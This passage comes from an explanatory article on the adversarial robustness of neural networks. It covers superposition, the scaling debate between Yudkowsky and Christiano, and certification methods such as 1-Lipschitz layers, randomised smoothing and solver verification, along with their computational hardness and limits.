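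Even when training moves towards a robust network, it may take far too long to reach it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, the best possible position, but for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. If the distance were exactly 1/ln t, it would be 0.14 after a thousand steps, 0.07 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion.

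### Features that share directions

A network can also confuse features that are robust on their own, because it may represent more features than it has units. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has a direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. Superposition works well as long as only a few features are present at a time, because they then interfere only a little with each other.

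An attacker can make all the interference between features add up in the same direction. Suppose a layer of 100 units represents 1,000 features in random directions. Two directions overlap by about 0.08 on average, ignoring signs. Changing one feature by 0.01 moves that feature's reading by 0.01, but changing each of the other 999 by 0.01, with the right signs, moves the same reading by about 0.8.

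In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they packed more features into each dimension (superposition). This is only a correlation, and a network with more features also gives an attacker more of them to change. In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks became more fragile when their weights were concentrated in fewer directions. Superposition could be the cause, but the team did not measure how the features overlapped, and a few directions that the weights stretch strongly are enough to explain the results.

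Crawford and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by superposition if each network arranges its features at random. Attacks that exploit the overlaps between features should then rarely transfer to a copy trained from different starting weights, but the stronger attacks usually transferred. Superposition could still explain this if training on the same data leads to similar arrangements.

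Critics also object that, in experiments published in 2022, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar performance. This account seems to predict the opposite, because a narrow layer has fewer units to carry the same information, so its features should overlap more and make the network easier to fool.

Defenders of the account reply that this prediction does not follow from it, because a deep network can spread its features over many layers. With the same number of parameters, a deep network also has more units in total than a shallow one. For example, ten layers of 100 units, with 100 inputs to each unit, have 100,000 weights and 1,000 units, while a single layer with 316 inputs has about the same number of weights but only 316 units. Critics answer that any information that has to pass through a narrow layer must still fit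 into its 100 units. Settling this would require measuring the overlap in both kinds of network.

### Directions the data leave open

Training data may also contain no information about most of the directions in which an attacker can change an input. In a fully connected first layer, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of training inputs to each unit's weights. If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image, the weights on it keep their random starting values unless training includes a penalty on large weights. An attacker can exploit those weights by brightening the pixel. The same is true of any direction at right angles to all the training images.

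A network can learn a badly wrong boundary even from data that vary in every direction. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, discusses an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points, one on each of two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network whose boundary was an ellipsoid made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, so it cut through at least one of the spheres.

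We can see how this happens by writing the boundary in 500 dimensions as

α₁x₁² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² = 1.

To separate the spheres completely, every α must lie between about 0.59 and 1. Suppose half are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all of them fall outside this range. On a random point of the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average α, 0.8, and would have to deviate by about eight standard deviations to cause an error. Errors on random points of the outer sphere are about as unlikely. Accuracy on random points therefore depends on little more than the average of the α's. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical inner point by about 0.26 without leaving the sphere.

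### Accidents or unintended lessons?

These explanations lead to different expectations about how much robustness further training can add, and AI safety researchers disagree about this. In 2018, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would keep producing functions with "weird squiggles", special inputs that look normal but break the intended classification. He did not expect any realistic amount of computing power to remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that classifying every altered image correctly probably just takes a larger network than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough capacity and data.

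Davis, writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks later evidence favours Christiano. The main example is a study by Gaziv and colleagues, who adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them with changes of Euclidean length up to 30. (Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.) The changes that fooled the classifiers also altered what people reported seeing when shown the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same length did not. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to rely on much the same features as people do.

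Davis also finds the work of Ilyas and colleagues encouraging, because gradient descent found patterns that predict the labels, as the training objective required. On this reading, we can get better behaviour by changing the objective. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from similar facts. If networks rely on fine detail that people ignore, then by default they don't learn what we want them to, and adversarial training may only treat the symptoms that its designers thought of.

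Other replies discussed how much scale would help. One pointed to an image model with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape rather than texture 87 per cent of the time, much closer to the human 96 per cent than earlier models. Another asked whether size had caused this or researchers had deliberately trained for it. A third mentioned KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself and still loses to adversarial strategies, so the problem is not limited to learning from human labels.

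The evidence so far fully supports neither prediction. Adversarial training has made networks much more robust, and Crawford and colleagues found that it protects well against bugs. But Bartoldson and colleagues' best network still misclassified many images that people could recognise, and their forecast suggests that more computing power alone will not fix this soon.

Success on image tests would also not cover the case that worries many people in AI safety, in which an AI system searches for the plan that a learned function scores highest. That search need not stay within 8/255 of anything in the training data. Davis points out that a function can evaluate almost all natural inputs correctly and still be unsafe for guiding a vast search over unnatural ones. The commenter who called adversarial training a treatment of symptoms adds that it needs both a list of allowed changes and a correct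 label for every altered input. We can assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its label the same, but people may not know the right label for an unfamiliar plan.

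## What does give a guarantee, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but doesn't guarantee robustness, since a better attack may still succeed. We can get a guarantee by building a network from layers that never enlarge a change, taking a vote among a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, or checking an existing network with a solver. These methods reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both.

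### Layers that never enlarge a change

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound is also at most 1 at any depth, and the network is called 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius is at least its margin divided by √2, so computing a certificate takes little more computation than classifying the image.

The simplest way to make such a layer is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm, but the resulting certificate can be loose. For example, diag(½, 2) and diag(2, ½) become diag(¼, 1) and diag(1, ¼), which together shrink every vector to a quarter of its length. Their combined Lipschitz constant is ¼, but the certificate is based on the upper bound of 1, so the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be.

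Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues collect many ways to make them. One of these, the Cayley transform, starts from a table of unrestricted numbers and subtracts the same table with its rows and columns swapped. If A is the result and I is the identity matrix, the layer uses the weights

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

In the 2 by 2 case, A has the rows (0, a) and (−a, 0). With a = 0.5, W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W sends (3, 1) to (1, 3), which has the same length. Training can change a freely, and every value of a gives a matrix that preserves length.

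Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) instead start with orthogonal matrices and multiply each by a small rotation at every training step. Small errors build up, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. They also prove that a filter sliding over a single-channel image, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore uses shifts combined with orthogonal matrices instead of ordinary convolutions.

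The nonlinearity needs attention too. ReLU has constant 1, but it discards negative numbers, and this makes some simple functions hard to build. For example, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) uses two weight matrices with spectral norm √2, so dividing each by its norm leaves only |x|/2. Hu and colleagues solve this by using the absolute value itself as the nonlinearity for some of the units. Another solution is a special residual layer, which in one dimension can compute

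x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|.

Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. A two-class classifier needs only one output, so the result covers any 1-Lipschitz score such a classifier could use.

As the fragile ten-layer network for cats and dogs showed, length-preserving layers are not enough without a large margin, so training also has to widen the margins. One suitable loss is

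max(0, √2·ε − margin),

where ε is the radius we want to certify and the margin counts as negative if the answer is wrong. For ε = 36/255, a common choice, the loss is zero once the margin reaches 0.2.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however steep. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classify the noisy copy, and repeat thousands of times. We then return the most common label.

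Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which shows that no change shorter than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. As before, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

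Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.645, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.927, or about 0.73.

Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. A move of a given length lowers p_A most if the region labelled A has a flat edge at right angles to the move. In that case, a move of length r lowers p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, it can raise p_B to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, both reach about 43 per cent at r = 0.73, so the original label must still be ahead for any shorter move.

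Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz bound. If we convert each vote share p to Φ⁻¹(p), the resulting function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original network is.

In practice, we have to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues classify 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes therefore takes stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

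The sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph, and certifying 50,000 photographs took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then calibrates the predictions so that the radii are valid with high probability.

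Ordinary classifiers also perform badly on very noisy images. One remedy is to clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The diffusion model's mistakes can still mislead the classifier, so Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to especially harmful mistakes and train the classifier on the cleaned images. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 64 per cent for changes of length up to 1, compared with 59 per cent for training on randomly chosen noise.

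### Checking a finished network

A solver can also check a network that wasn't designed for certification. It searches for an allowed input at which another label scores at least as high as the original. If it finds one, the network is not robust there. If it can rule one out, it proves that the answer is stable.

ReLU makes the problem difficult because every unit can be on or off. Let z be the total entering a unit and y its output, and suppose that the allowed inputs keep z between l and u. If l is at least 0, then y = z, and if u is at most 0, then y = 0. Otherwise the solver introduces a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires

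y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 gives y = z, and setting a = 0 gives y = 0. In the first cat-and-dog network, for example, the first hidden unit receives 0.2 when the input is (3, 2.8). If each input value can change by up to 0.3, this total can range from −0.4 to 0.8, so the solver has to consider both cases. Cat leads by at least 0.8 in each, so the answer cannot change. With k undecided units, there can be 2^k cases.

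Relaxed verification avoids this growth by giving up some precision. If a can be any number between 0 and 1, the problem becomes much easier, but the solver then allows impossible outputs. In the example, it would allow y to be as high as 0.27 when z = 0, although ReLU gives 0.

Interval bound propagation, which takes even less computation, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. At the input (3, 1), with changes of up to ε in each value, h₁ is at least 2 − 2ε and h₂ is at least 4 − 2ε. The lead is 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 10, so it is at least 2 − 8ε, which proves robustness only for ε below 0.25. The true limit is 0.5. The bound is too loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₂ to rise, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₂ to fall. Guarantees proved by relaxation are still correct, even though loose bounds like this one can leave some true guarantees unproved.

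Solvers can also help find a smaller Lipschitz bound for a whole network. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), one such method reduced the bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. With the same margin, this makes the certified radius 2.6 times larger.

### The best certified accuracies

The table shows certified accuracy against image changes of limited Euclidean length. The 1-Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues' largest networks, and the smoothing results come from Hedayatnia and colleagues. The last column gives each method's accuracy on unaltered images.

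| Images | Largest change | Method | Certified accuracy | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Smoothing | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Smoothing | 46.6% | 75.2% |
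| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | 1-Lipschitz | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1-Lipschitz | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 3 | Smoothing | 29% | 68% |

On ImageNet, smoothing scores about 42 points higher than the 1-Lipschitz network for the same size of change. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so their figure could be off by about 9 points either way, but that is much smaller than the gap. Smoothing needs 10,000 runs of a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 87 million to certify one photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network has two billion weights but needs only one run, and its certificate doesn't depend on a random sample.

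The comparison on CIFAR-10 is closer, with the two methods about level for changes of 0.25 to 0.28. Smoothing does better for larger changes, since it certifies more images at 0.5 than the 1-Lipschitz network does at 0.42, but it is much less accurate on unaltered images. These may not be the best results smoothing can achieve, because Hedayatnia and colleagues used a fairly small classifier, ResNet-110, to make their comparison with earlier methods fair. One of those methods, from 2019, did better at 0.25, certifying 74.9 per cent of images, and was 84.3 per cent accurate on unaltered ones.

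Networks look much more robust when tested with attacks than when their robustness has to be proved. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's collection kept 87.28 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of length up to 0.5, about 24 percentage points more than smoothing can certify. The two figures are for different networks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from weaknesses that attacks miss and how much from guarantees that understate robustness.

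Some recent results look better because they use a different norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 84.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.5, but it measures a change by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. This sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length, so a limit of 0.5 on the sum allows fewer changes than the same limit on the length. The method is nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing because it treats the network as linear near each image. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

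More data and larger networks improve the 1-Lipschitz results. Adding computer-generated images to CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent with the same design. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5 per cent, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

Hu and colleagues also varied the size of their network on 400 of the ImageNet classes, for changes of length up to 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. With the width fixed, going from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4 to 26.9 per cent, but going to 128 layers made no further difference. These gains are consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's argument that a smooth fit needs many parameters.

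### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are hard to make 1-Lipschitz because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, a design that replaces every unsuitable part. For example, it compares the directions of the tokens instead of multiplying their raw values, and it uses a different form of normalisation. Brau and colleagues consider such designs more useful for stable training than for certification, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

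Smoothing avoids the problem because it uses only the transformer's predictions. The ImageNet classifier in Hedayatnia and colleagues' system is BEiT-v2, an image transformer, so their 64 per cent is guaranteed for a system that contains attention. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and small changes to the input may still easily alter the prediction of the transformer on its own.

Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method for text that measures change by Levenshtein distance, because Euclidean length is not a natural measure there. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant for this distance, so a single run can certify that a small number of edits will not change the classification.

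### Guarantees against weight changes

Layers with constant 1 also help against weight changes. Take a network of K such layers without offsets, and suppose that the nonlinearity never makes a vector longer. If the input has length B and each weight matrix changes by at most u in spectral norm, the recursion behind Neyshabur and colleagues' bound shows that the scores move by at most

B·((1 + u)^K − 1).

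A CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 30. With 32 layers and a margin of 0.2, the answer cannot change if u is below about 0.00015, or 0.015 per cent of each layer's norm. The same kind of calculation for AlexNet allowed changes of only two parts in a billion. But 4-bit rounding makes changes far larger than 0.015 per cent, so this guarantee would not cover ordinary compression.

In principle, smoothing could protect the weights too. The theorem also holds when the noise is added to weights instead of pixels, so we could take a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the network. With σ = 0.001 and 10,000 votes, the largest possible radius would be about 0.0032, measured over all the weights together.

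Smoothing the training objective, as Delattre does, may help in practice, but low curvature at the current weights does not prove that a given change is harmless.

### Why checking is hard in the worst case

Exact verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, we have a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and must decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all.

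Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns any such list into a network with one hidden layer and four working units per condition. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1. The largest output it can produce is

(m − k)/3,

where m is the number of conditions and k is the smallest number that any choice of values leaves unsatisfied. For example, eight conditions on three variables can rule out all eight possible choices, one each. At least one condition then always fails, and the largest output is 7/3. If we replace one condition with a copy of another, some choice satisfies them all and the largest output is 8/3. A verifier can therefore solve the puzzle by checking whether the output ever exceeds 2.5.

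3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. A verifier that always gave exact answers in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of even a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) for both the Euclidean and the largest-coordinate norm. With three layers, even approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 avoid this calculation because the designer sets the bound in advance.

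### Random noise in the parameters does not help

Soltanalian's result from July 2026 shows that some networks remain hard to check even after a little noise is added to their weights and offsets, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the weights lining up perfectly. The starting weights and offsets lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048.

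The proof uses an earlier theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of conditions that can all be satisfied at once from lists in which at most 90 per cent can be. For a list of m conditions, the network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

Soltanalian then bounds the effect of the noise by multiplying the change in each parameter by the most influence that parameter can have on the output, and summing the results. These influences total at most 23m, and the average size of the noise is about 0.8/2,048, so the bound is about 0.009m on average, while the margin is about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03 per cent for 64 conditions. This bound is a guarantee against weight changes, but it covers only networks built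 to encode these puzzles.

Therefore, no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time on noisy versions of every network, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, so it does not show that trained networks are hard to check. For example, verification may still be easy if only a few units are undecided.

### Which hardness results survive?

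Some claims about verification relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that every method for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that week in *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new method takes roughly exp(n/√(log n)) time for n variables. Ignoring constants, this divides the exponent by only about 3.7 for a million variables. The time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes.

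The refutation does not affect the NP-hardness results, which assume only that P ≠ NP. It also does not affect Soltanalian's result, which makes the somewhat stronger assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and up to n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions is at most of order n^((ℓ−1)d). For a network with 100 hidden units in one layer, this bound is about a million with three inputs and 10^20 with ten. Froese and colleagues concluded that no method could do much better than this kind of search, but their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation of that hypothesis leaves their conclusion without support. As far as anyone knows, a much faster method could exist, though the refutation does not provide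 one.

They also showed that having few inputs probably does not make verification easy. We might hope for a running time such as 2^d·N³, where N is the length of the network's description, which grows exponentially only in d. Their proof rules out all running times of this kind if two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different. Nobody has shown that the classes are the same. But one reason for thinking them different was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false if they were the same, and this reason no longer holds because the hypothesis is false.

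### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes that are small in the stated norm. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one of the 256 colour steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.52. A certificate for changes of length up to 1 therefore does not cover this change, even though nobody would see it. The standard attack on ImageNet allows four steps per value, for a length of up to 6.1, twice the largest change in the table. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of eight steps per value allows a length of up to 1.74. The table's figures therefore give little information about robustness to those attacks.

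Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change it by an even larger Euclidean distance while leaving the picture essentially the same. A certificate does not show whether the network is robust or fragile to changes larger than the certified radius.

A certificate shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so we can compute a radius even for a meaningless pattern. The certified accuracies in the table come from test images similar to the training images and could be much lower for other kinds of images.

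Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic and a correct program. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found serious errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test digits as robust to changes of length up to 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

The power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, can give too low a value if it is stopped early. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector grows. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and the starting vector (0.1, 1), the estimate is only 1.19 after three steps, although the true norm is 2. Stopping there would make the certified radius about 1.7 times too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early gives a radius that is too small but still valid.
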